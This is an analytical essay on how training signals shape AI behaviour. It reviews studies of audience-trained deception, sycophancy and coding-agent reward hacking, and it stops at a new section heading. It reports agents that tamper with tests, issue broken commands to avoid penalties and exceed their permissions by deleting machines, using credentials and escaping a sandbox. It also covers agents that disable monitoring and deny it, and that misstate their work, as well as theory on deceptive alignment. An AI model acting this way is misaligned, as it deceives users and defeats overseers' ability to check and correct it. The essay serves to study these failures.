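El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when models compete for customers, voters or readers. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles, and told them to write truthful sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, each of whom chose between two messages. El and Zou then trained the models on the messages the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

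The table shows results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained model's messages no better than the original's. Another model, GPT-4o, checked each message against its source to find the misleading ones.

| Task | Model | Win rate against original | Misleading before training | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
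| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The widely quoted figures in the paper's abstract make the trade-off look tidier than it is. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deception by 5.7%, and the one that raised deception by 14% raised sales by 5.9%. The abstract's election figures also combine results from two models.

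The rises are also relative to low starting points. Each test covered 1,024 messages, so Qwen's misleading sales pitches went from about 9 to 13 and Llama's from about 23 to 27. These differences could easily be chance. Qwen's misleading social media posts went from 17 to 49, which is very unlikely to be chance. Llama's fell from about 80 to 57, even as its posts became more popular. Populist rhetoric started at about a quarter of campaign statements and rose by one to three percentage points in every comparison.

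El and Zou repeated the work with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Populism rose again, and so did misleading sales pitches. Election disinformation didn't change on average. Encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts fell slightly, although it had risen with the first audience. El and Zou call only the first two effects robust, and even that seems generous for sales, given the small counts.

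The best-supported finding is that training for an audience can make messages less truthful, by an amount that depends on the model, the task and the audience. This probably happens because the audience sees the message but not the product description. When one pitch included an invented "soft and flexible silicone" case, nobody in the audience could mark it down for that. The traveller likewise couldn't see the failed booking.

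### How far to trust simulated people

Simulated users are cheap, and an experimenter can vary them at will. But they are language models, and may prefer a style because it resembles their own. They also don't get bored, ask a friend for advice or come back to complain when something they were promised, such as a ticket, turns out not to exist. El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabricated claims, which might reduce the harm.

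They also ran one check with people. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions, and in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%) they said the trained Llama model's version would make them more likely to buy. The figure for the simulated audience was almost the same, at 55.9%. So the gain in persuasiveness carried over to human readers, at least for sales. But the participants weren't spending money or receiving the product, so the check provides little evidence about whether customers would later punish a false description.

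Real deployments could also be worse than the simulations. A company with hundreds of millions of users has far more feedback and stronger training methods than these small experiments used. Meta's trouble with thumbs-up ratings shows that real feedback can be exploited too, but these experiments are not a basis for estimating the size of the effects in any commercial chatbot.

### Where the flattery of real models comes from

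The strongest evidence against the usual explanation comes from testing models partway through training. Few developers release these earlier versions, but Yang and colleagues found them for three models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, all with 3 to 8 billion weights. They tested each model after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and in its final form.

Three tests measure sycophancy, with higher scores meaning more of it. The pushback test measures how often a model abandons a correct maths or medical answer when the user objects. The opinion test, based on Perez's work, measures how often the model adopts the user's view on politics or philosophy. The social test measures whether the model validates people, avoids direct guidance and accepts their framing when they ask for advice.

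| Test | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
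| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the fine-tuned model's score was already at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest rise after fine-tuning, from 81.8 to 93.5 for OLMo 3's opinions, came in a later stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which the usual explanation doesn't cover.

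One might object that a model scoring 85 has little room to get worse. Odds help here, because they can keep growing when a percentage is near its ceiling. In the idealised theory of preference training,

odds of flattering after training = odds before × e^(*g*/β)

where *g* is the reward for the flattering reply minus the reward for the honest one, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If *g*/β is 0.7, the odds double. That takes a model from 20% flattery to 33%, but from 90% only to 95%. On this scale, Tülu 3's rise from 84.8 to 92.0 on opinions is a doubling, which is substantial. But across all nine rows, preference training multiplied the odds by an average of only 1.08 (the geometric mean), because several rows went down. The ceiling hides one large effect and doesn't rescue the general claim.

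Yang and colleagues also looked for flattery in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers, checked that strengthening or weakening it could change the models' behaviour, and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. Fine-tuning examples triggered it about as strongly as preference examples, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all for fine-tuning. However, the high-scoring datasets contained many cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may reflect tone as well as flattery.

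The same analysis found that, in all three families, the preferred responses scored as more sycophantic than the rejected ones, which favours the usual explanation. However, this bias in the preferences didn't make the models much more sycophantic overall in these training recipes.

### Different tests, different origins

Other studies point to later stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy. It also argues that studies disagree partly because of how researchers measure sycophancy. A model may change its answer because the user's claim strongly influences it or because it held its original answer weakly. Counting changed answers doesn't distinguish between these causes, and post-training affects how firmly a model holds its answers far more than how much a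 user's claim influences it.

That could explain the pretrained models' high pushback scores, the strangest numbers in the table. A model that is unsure whether 17 × 6 is 102 will drop the answer under slight pressure, even if it has no tendency to please anyone. Fine-tuning may then have made the models more confident in their arithmetic without making them less deferential.

Different kinds of sycophancy may also begin at different times. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which a model began to follow answers suggested in the question very early in pretraining. This isn't surprising, because pretraining data contains many conversations in which one person goes along with another. In another study it describes, pretrained models rarely gave up a correct answer when the user merely challenged it, but they did after post-training. This second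 result doesn't show whether fine-tuning or preference training is responsible, because post-training includes both.

### Reconciling the results

Yang and colleagues' result is good evidence about three small models with open recipes. It shouldn't be applied directly to ChatGPT, because those recipes don't train on live feedback from users, as OpenAI's April update and Williams and colleagues' experiment did. It is closer to the test of Anthropic's reward model, which also had little effect either way. These results are consistent with each other if ordinary preference data adds little flattery and raw user ratings add more, but nobody has compared the two in the same model.

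Another reason for caution is that the tests can miss harmful behaviour. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model's scores on standard sycophancy tests hardly changed, even though it encouraged vulnerable users to take drugs. Yang and colleagues' tests are broader, but they too average over fixed sets of questions, so they might not show whether preference training had taught a model to treat a few people differently.

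Flattery that starts early in training can also be amplified later. The formula above multiplies whatever flattery a model starts with, so user feedback can increase it sharply even if most of it came from fine-tuning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) presents a theory of how reinforcement learning from human feedback causes such amplification. It proposes a version of training that prevents any increase in agreement while otherwise staying as close as possible to the usual result. Pretraining can help explain why GPT-4o flattered people at all, but it doesn't explain well why the model got worse from one update to the next.

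Even the fine-tuning data may reflect people's preferences, because much of it was written by frontier models that had already been through preference training. A small model trained to imitate them could learn their flattery without being trained on any user ratings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but can't measure it, since the frontier models' training methods are secret. They also scored a separately collected set of human preferences, and it triggered the sycophancy pattern less than either the fine-tuning or the preference data, which is mild evidence against this explanation, though from a single dataset.

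The researchers conclude that developers' choice of data may be more to blame than users' preferences. Their results suggest that filtering flattery out of fine-tuning data is worth trying. But they overstate the contrast between developers and users, because developers also decide whether to train on users' ratings and how much weight to give them.

### The experiment that would decide it

The deciding experiment would start from one pretrained model and fine-tune two versions, one on the usual data and one on data with flattery removed, preferably written by people so that the model avoids picking up flattery from other models. Each version would then be copied three times, with one copy given no preference training, one trained on paid annotators' choices, and one trained on ratings from real users. Both kinds of preference training would need the same amount of data and the same limit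 on how far the model may move from its starting point.

If the usual fine-tuning data is the main cause, the three models built on it should flatter about equally, and the three built on clean data should flatter less. If user ratings are the main cause, the models trained on them should flatter more than the others, whichever fine-tuning data they started with. Both could contribute, and the experiment would also show whether ratings amplify existing flattery or can create it in models that had almost none.

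To measure the effects of training, researchers would need to use questions with known answers, separately analyse the conversations of users who give unusually high ratings, and ask users some weeks later whether the advice had helped. Detecting a rise in flattering replies from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 replies per model. A bigger obstacle is that two training runs with identical settings can produce models that behave differently, so each of the six combinations would need several runs.

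An academic team could afford to run this experiment with a small model and low-stakes topics, such as feedback on essays, though it would have to recruit enough real users. Only OpenAI can settle the narrower question of how the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data affected GPT-4o, by retraining the April version without that data.

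## Training for usefulness

To avoid training a model to flatter users, a developer can reward it for completing tasks. Users may enjoy false praise, such as being told that a mistaken essay is bold, but someone can often check whether a task was done without asking how the user feels. For example, a bug can crash a program even if its owner liked the model's reply. Users and employers also pay for results, so a company that charges a flat subscription has little reason to stretch a five-minute job into an hour, and it may lose customers if its model deletes their files.

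This argument holds only if somebody runs the check, the check covers what the customer wants, and the customer notices a bad result and traces it to the model. Software is a good place to see how often these conditions hold, because checks on code are easy to run and companies train models heavily on them.

### How tests become rewards

A coding agent is a model that works through a programming task in many steps, reading and editing files and running commands. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes how it trains one in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The agent receives a request and a copy of a codebase on an isolated machine. It makes several separate attempts, and a scoring procedure rates the code for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice. Training then compares the attempts.

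Suppose the agent tries to fix a bug eight times and three attempts pass the tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.375. Training makes each attempt more or less likely based on how far its score is from the average, which is +0.625 for the passes and −0.375 for the failures. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the attempts provide no training signal.

Now suppose the task is impossible, and one of the eight attempts passes by altering the tests. The average reward is 0.125, so the cheating attempt gets +0.875 and each honest one gets −0.125. If the task were solvable and four honest attempts had also passed, the cheating attempt would have got only +0.375. Training therefore reinforces undetected cheating most strongly on tasks that can't be solved honestly.

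Small preferences can also have too much influence. Some training methods divide these pushes by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight attempts pass but one loses 0.01 for clumsy style, the division gives that attempt a push of −2.6, while an outright failure in the first example would get only −0.8. Cursor leaves out the division for this reason.

The training of Composer, Cursor's agent, rewards style and communication, and it penalises habits such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Engineers add such rewards when they see a need. At one point, Composer began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. It also sometimes stopped using any tool except the command line.

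Cursor also penalises effort, using a formula that makes each extra step cost less as the work gets longer:

penalty = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

Here *x* measures effort by combining the text the model produces and reads with the number of steps it takes, while *k* and *q* set the curve. With invented values of 1 for *k* and 0.5 for *q*, the first three units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, but three more after the first 99 add only 0.3. The agent learns to handle easy requests quickly and can still spend a long time on hard ones.

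The bug-finding tool SWE-Check was trained with a penalty for slow answers, based on how long users would wait. Feng and colleagues measured how long their coworkers waited before switching to something else. If 60% had moved on after a given time, an answer that took that long had roughly 0.6 subtracted from its score. At first the penalty made the model faster with almost no loss of accuracy, but further gains in speed made it noticeably less accurate. The team had to decide how much accuracy to give up based on how people used the product.

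### What tests miss

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) explains that coding agents have many opportunities to do this because the usual reward depends only on the final state of the code. An agent can earn it by finding the original programmer's fix, changing the tests, or writing code that handles the visible tests and little else. The code then passes even though the agent never did the debugging that the task was supposed to teach.

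*SpecBench* (2026) measures this by giving agents a description of a program and tests that try each feature separately. It then runs hidden tests that combine the features, as a real user would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates widened by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* treats the whole gap as reward hacking, on the grounds that a genuine solution would pass both sets. That seems too strong, because an honest programmer can also get each feature working and then fail to make them work together, which leaves the customer with a broken program too.

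Developers can make cheating harder. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of whether agents can keep building on their own code, rebuilds each program from its source and prevents the agent's code from reading the expected answers. An agent gets zero if fewer tests run than expected. Where the official tests are public, the graders also use altered versions whose answers the agent hasn't seen. Its developers attacked their own graders to look for gaps. These precautions make the score harder to fake, but it still doesn't measure anything the tests leave out.

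Cursor reports that public coding benchmarks often track real usefulness only loosely. They mostly measure whether code works, while programmers also care about readability, cost and how the agent behaves during the job. The tasks also differ. A typical task from Cursor's own engineers has a 390-character request and a solution that changes 181 lines of code, while tasks in two common public benchmarks typically have descriptions at least three times as long and solutions that change 7 to 10 lines. Much of the work in real tasks is figuring out what a brief request means, and only the person who wrote it can say whether the agent understood it correctly.

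### Cursor's five-hour cycle

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes how Cursor trains Composer on users' behaviour. Cursor gives users the current checkpoint of the model and records how they respond. It collects billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and turns users' behaviour into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, checks that the new version hasn't become worse on a set of tests, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

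Cursor's signals are much easier to trace to a single reply than the number of daily active users is. Users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, and by keeping or removing it they judge a particular piece of work. The short cycle also means Composer mostly learns from its own recent behaviour. Jackson and colleagues say learning from an older version's behaviour would increase the risk of overoptimisation.

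In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes and users had been keeping 80% of edits, they would now keep about 81.8%. The post gives no starting rates, group sizes or margins of error, so it's hard to judge how much the gains matter. But kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups are closer measures of usefulness than session length, because a programmer who keeps an edit has usually decided that it works.

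### Two exploits

Even so, Composer learned ways to score well without doing the work. One involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Jackson and colleagues describe the model's broken commands as deliberate, but the behaviour could develop without any plan. Each failed attempt made similar attempts less likely, which shifted probability to other actions. Broken commands became more likely because training never penalised them. Cursor fixed the problem by counting them as failures.

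In the other exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Suppose a kept edit earns 1, a rejected edit loses 1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept then has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking is better, as it is for any edit with less than a 50% chance. If a question earns −0.4 instead, asking is better only when the chance is below 30%. These values are invented, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that the answer will lead to a better edit.

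Cursor wants its model to ask questions when a request is unclear, but its reward did not discourage asking too many. Engineers noticed in their monitoring that the model was editing less often, and they changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing, which would otherwise have fallen sharply. Meta had worried about the opposite problem, that thumbs-up ratings could teach a model to skip necessary questions. Neither signal accounted for how useful a question was, which a reward needs to do.

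### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are using the model. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but users who need working code are less likely to accept the result, so each attempted hack alerts developers to a problem.

Cursor's argument assumes that "our reward truly captures what users want". Raising the reward would then improve the product by definition, but reward hacking is a problem because that assumption fails. The post also doesn't show users catching either exploit. Cursor found the drop in editing through its own monitoring, and the post doesn't credit users with spotting the broken commands.

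SWE-Check provides better support for the claim. Colleagues who used it complained that it kept reporting bugs it could have ruled out by looking up a definition. Feng's team realised that the agent had no efficient way to do this, gave it new tools and retrained it. Users readily report false alarms, which waste their time immediately, but they don't complain about a missed bug until it causes trouble, so the team also tested the model on code with known bugs.

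Harm that takes time to appear is a problem for a training cycle this short. If a faulty edit causes a crash 30 days later, Cursor could have released 144 updates in the meantime, each trained partly on the assumption that edits like it were fine. Harm can also stay hidden. According to Forkast, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, often played down or left out its cheating when it summarised its work for users, though it had called the conduct cheating in its written reasoning. A user who read only the summary might keep the work and not complain.

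Some users can't verify the work at all. A beginner may be unable to tell safe code from unsafe code, and agents now produce more code than even an expert can review. The harm may also fall on someone other than the user, such as visitors to a website whose data leaks because of a fault its owner never sees. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should help with failures that appear when the program runs, but it won't help much with those that only a careful reading would reveal, since there will be more code to read.

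### Agents that overreach

Training that rewards completed tasks can favour persistence, because an agent that gives up on a long task usually gets no reward. Persistence is much of what makes an agent useful. But in 2026 OpenAI and outside evaluators reported agents that carried on when they should have stopped, went beyond their permissions or overstated what they had done.

OpenAI documented all of these in its system card for GPT-5.6, a report published with the model. It took records of its own staff's coding sessions, cut them off partway and had GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, continue them. Sol did things that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In actual use, one agent had permission to delete three virtual machines, couldn't find them, and ran a destructive clean-up on three others. Another used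 login credentials without authorisation. A third changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it hadn't.

In a similar simulation of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, however, Sol misrepresented finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI compared many behaviours without correcting for the number of comparisons, so this figure is tentative. Still, it is a reason not to assume that training agents to finish tasks makes them less honest in every setting.

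Cheating also made Sol's ability hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. The Decoder reports that METR's estimate for Sol was 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating. METR (2026) conducted the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post about it. METR found it reassuring that the misconduct was so obvious, but warned that if future models' misconduct is less visible, they may have learned to avoid detection.

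Reports from customers are harder to interpret. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes serious losses, but it is an AI-generated summary and doesn't show why the model behaved as it did. Common Dreams covered a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, that collected posts on X about AI systems lying or disobeying and found that such reports had become nearly five times as common in about six months. Some of that increase could come from more people using agents or posting about them.

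### What the disclosures say about causes

A report that an agent deleted the wrong files documents a behaviour but not its cause. To show that training for task completion caused it, a developer would need to know what earned reward and whether changing that reward changed the behaviour. OpenAI's disclosures vary a lot in how much of this evidence they provide.

The GPT-5.6 system card says only that OpenAI suspects increased persistence is part of the cause. It adds that the effects can be stronger when the system prompt stresses persistence. So some of the overreach may come from an agent's instructions, which the people deploying it can change without retraining the model.

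OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for very long periods. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its user told it to post results only to an internal channel, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way round the restrictions and then submitted its results publicly. OpenAI paused access to the model.

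OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long jobs. Training the model to remember them helped it stay within bounds for longer. Because the improvement followed a change in training, it is useful evidence about cause. It suggests that models sometimes overstep a limit because they have lost track of it, which needs a different remedy from excessive eagerness to finish.

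In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company for pausing and for disclosing what happened. But he argues that a model that completes its task by getting round its instructions shows the most classic failure of alignment, and that better memory and monitoring only make incidents rarer. The memory result partly answers this, since a model that forgets a restriction isn't knowingly defying it. But it doesn't explain the cases in which an agent acknowledged the restriction in its written reasoning and went ahead anyway.

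The best evidence that rewards played a part comes from the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, agents taking OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers. For its technical report, OpenAI reviewed the earlier training of the models involved. In one task, an agent was asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Another task, much like the impossible one in the example with eight attempts, required a change that the agent's tools couldn't make, and the agent earned a reward by going outside them.

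Such behaviour became more common over training runs that contributed to the main model in the incident. The technical report says that the rewards reinforced it, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says more cautiously that this "may have contributed" to what happened in July. The caution is reasonable because the model was also becoming more capable during training, which can let it find shortcuts that an earlier version couldn't. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without rewards for the cheating.

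Training may have made the behaviour possible, but the task and the instructions strongly affected whether it appeared. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents allowed to work longer were also more likely to join in. When OpenAI later gave models the instructions and software it uses in its products, their tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

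OpenAI points out that finding an unexpected shortcut is often what a user wants, which makes it hard to decide which shortcuts to penalise. Automated graders also treat them inconsistently. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, argued of the Hugging Face agents that when a scoring program misses the cheating, "it pays out anyway".

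Two later incidents still lack an explanation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent was told not to send messages during a search and took this as a reason to turn off automatic security alerts. Another removed a monitoring tool while moving a program to match a reference version, then denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no "satisfying explanation". Over-persistence might explain why an agent removed something that kept it from finishing a task, but it doesn't explain why the agent denied doing so.

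### Finishing and learning

An agent can do exactly what its user asks, stay within its permissions and report honestly, yet still fail the user if the request differs from their longer-term interest, as with the student who wanted to learn to write but asked for a finished essay.

In an invented example, a junior programmer asks an agent to fix a kind of bug that comes up once a week. With the agent's help, each fix takes ten minutes. If the agent gives hints instead, the first fix takes 70 minutes, but the programmer learns the method and each later fix takes four minutes alone. The finished fixes are more useful until week 11, when the total times are equal, and the lesson is more useful after that. By week 20, the programmer who learned the method has spent 146 minutes instead of 200.

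Cursor's training signals would favour fixing a programmer's code over teaching the programmer to fix it, because the signals arrive within about an hour. In that time, a good fix produces an edit that the programmer keeps, while a lesson produces questions, no edit and possibly an irritated reply. The lesson would look much like Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky work, so penalising that habit could also discourage teaching.

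A longer horizon isn't always better. The programmer may have a release tonight or never see this bug again, and agents may become good enough that the skill stops mattering. The employer who pays for the tool may also have different goals from the person using it. An agent that withheld a working fix for the user's own good would overreach by replacing the task it was given with one it judged better.

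The programmer could settle this by telling the agent at the start whether they want to finish the task or learn from it. The company would then need to judge learning sessions by whether the programmer needed less help with the next bug.

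## Whether a model comes to pursue the metric it was trained on

Composer issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment singled out the users who would reward bad advice. A model could learn either behaviour without any notion of a score, even though both looked like attempts to protect one.

People who say that a chatbot "wants" engagement could mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the model has traits that raised a metric during training. A stronger claim is that the model has information about what will earn a reward and acts on that information. The strongest is that it pursues the metric for its own sake, and would choose a higher score over whatever the score was supposed to measure.

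### One flattering chatbot, three explanations

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings and the chatbot learns to praise every essay. The company then changes the scoring so that praise for weak essays loses points.

| What the chatbot learned | It reads that blunt replies now score higher | It gets a chance to edit its own score |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of flattering | Keeps flattering until more training wears the habit away | Ignores the chance |
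| To predict what will score well and act on it | Turns blunt at once | Depends on why it follows the score |
| To want the score itself | Turns blunt at once | Edits the score |

As long as flattery raises ratings, all three chatbots flatter equally, so the company can't tell them apart by their ratings. A chatbot may also pursue a high score as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. If it learned that nobody would use today's scores, it would have no reason to pursue them, whereas a chatbot that pursued the score for its own sake would continue.

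Turning blunt doesn't prove that a chatbot is pursuing the score either. A chatbot trying to do what its developer intended would also turn blunt, because the new scoring is a clue to those intentions. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to test a case where the score conflicts with the developer's wishes.

### Why reward might not become the goal

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a model with reward doesn't necessarily make it pursue reward. In Turner's account, the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever processing inside the model led to the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. If the robot was processing information about trash and bins, the reward strengthens that processing. It strengthens processing about the button only if such processing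 was already there and helped to produce the action. Turner therefore expected trained models to care mainly about things that accompany reward, such as tidy rooms. Selecting models for high reward doesn't guarantee that they will care about reward itself, since evolution selected humans for spreading their genes and few people make that their aim.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that thoughts about reward appear only late in training. A language model's training data includes text about graders and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward, so training can strengthen reasoning such as "the tests will probably check this" from the start. Turner conceded this in 2025 and said that the question is empirical. Varied training adds to the problem because working out what the grader rewards helps with every task, unlike a trick that helps only with writing sonnets.

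*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the purpose a system is trained for from any goal the system itself pursues. A bottle cap is meant to keep water in, but it pursues no goal. The paper calls a trained model a mesa-optimiser if it searches possible actions for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Training scores a model on its outputs, so this inner objective can differ from the one the developer chose. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a door and every door in training is red, heading for red things works as well as heading for doors, and the difference shows only when the doors are another colour.

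A model can also know what the training objective is without adopting it as its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues call the former modelling the objective and the latter internalising it. They worry about a model that knows the objective, has a different goal reaching beyond the current round of training, and expects training to end. Such a model may pursue the training objective until then to keep its own goal from being changed, which they call deceptive alignment. In their example, an agent goes through two rounds of training and then three rounds of use. The developer wants it to go to corner A, but it wants to reach corner B. If it goes to B immediately, it reaches B only once, because training then replaces its goal. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it keeps its goal and can go to B in all three rounds of use.

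That argument applies only to a model that searches internally for ways to reach a goal, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well when training produces one. A chatbot that flatters out of habit, for example, has no inner objective to hide. But the red-door problem can arise without such a search, because a habit of heading for red things would go wrong in the same way.

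Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, don't commit to one kind of goal. Training selects on behaviour, they argue, so it favours any motive that leads to the behaviour it selects. In the simplest version of their model, three kinds of motive do equally well:

- A fitness-seeker aims at reward, at being deployed, or at something closely tied to them.
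- A schemer has some other long-term goal and behaves well in training to gain the power to pursue it.
- A kludge is a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn a high reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, includes saying sycophantic things to users among its examples.

This assumes that the model is good at acting on its motives and that training is thorough enough to find the behaviour that scores highest. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a patchwork of habits to become less likely as training becomes more varied, because aiming to score well still helps in an unfamiliar task, while an old habit may not. But they think it quite plausible that companies use few enough kinds of reward for a patchwork to be enough.

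One objection is that a theory compatible with such different motives predicts very little. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that selection alone doesn't determine a model's motives, which also depend on what it learned in pretraining and on the order of events in training. If training penalises a model early on for one way of cheating, the model may never try a subtler version that would have scored well. The follow-up adds that the theory omits a model's own reflection on its aims, which might shape them more than anything else.

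### From flattery to tampering

In 2024, Carson Denison and others at Anthropic tested whether learning to flatter users could lead a model to tamper with its own reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, first by agreeing with users' politics and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. They then gave the model access to a mock-up of the code that computed its reward. Over about 33,000 trials, it altered the code less than once in every 700, while a model without this training never did so in 100,000 trials.

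So gaming can spread from tasks that reward it to more serious gaming that nobody trained. But the low rate also fits Turner's view, because the model almost never took an obvious way to get more reward. Companies have since greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, so the rate is a poor guide to current models.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported a much broader effect. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its instructions or through training on invented documents, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. One trick was to end the program before any test could fail. After learning to cheat, the model also, in separate evaluations, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because nobody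 trained the model to do these other things.

Helping a malicious user earned the model no reward, so the result doesn't show that it was pursuing reward. One explanation is that training a model to do something it associates with bad behaviour makes it more like a badly behaved character in general.

Anthropic's test of framing supports this. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. This technique is called inoculation prompting. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives examples of framings that range from asking the model to cheat "whenever you get the opportunity" to warning that only "dangerously misaligned AIs" would do so. Cheating earns the same reward under either instruction, so the reward alone can't explain the difference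 in misalignment.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. All four learned to cheat when their instructions described the tricks, but misalignment beyond cheating was inconsistent. One of the most misaligned models framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test but misbehaved in at most 5.5% of trials on three others. In two models, misalignment rose after training on the documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic hadn't seen this. Some of the effect may therefore come from the documents rather than the rewards.

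The institute's test of inoculation prompting also gave less clear results. Golechha and colleagues trained one small model under six versions of the instructions, and the worst behaviour on two tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence against Anthropic's finding, but it's a reason not to rely on the technique yet.

Training a model on documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour doesn't seem to protect it from emergent misalignment when it later learns to hack. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found this using about 56,000 such documents.

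Framing can also make cheating depend on a cue. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly 100% of the time when a line in their training instructions pointed to the loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed the line. The models seem to have learned to cheat in response to that line rather than to pursue reward in general. But something similar to the line might trigger the cheating again, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only when such triggers are present.

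### Do models act on what they expect to be scored?

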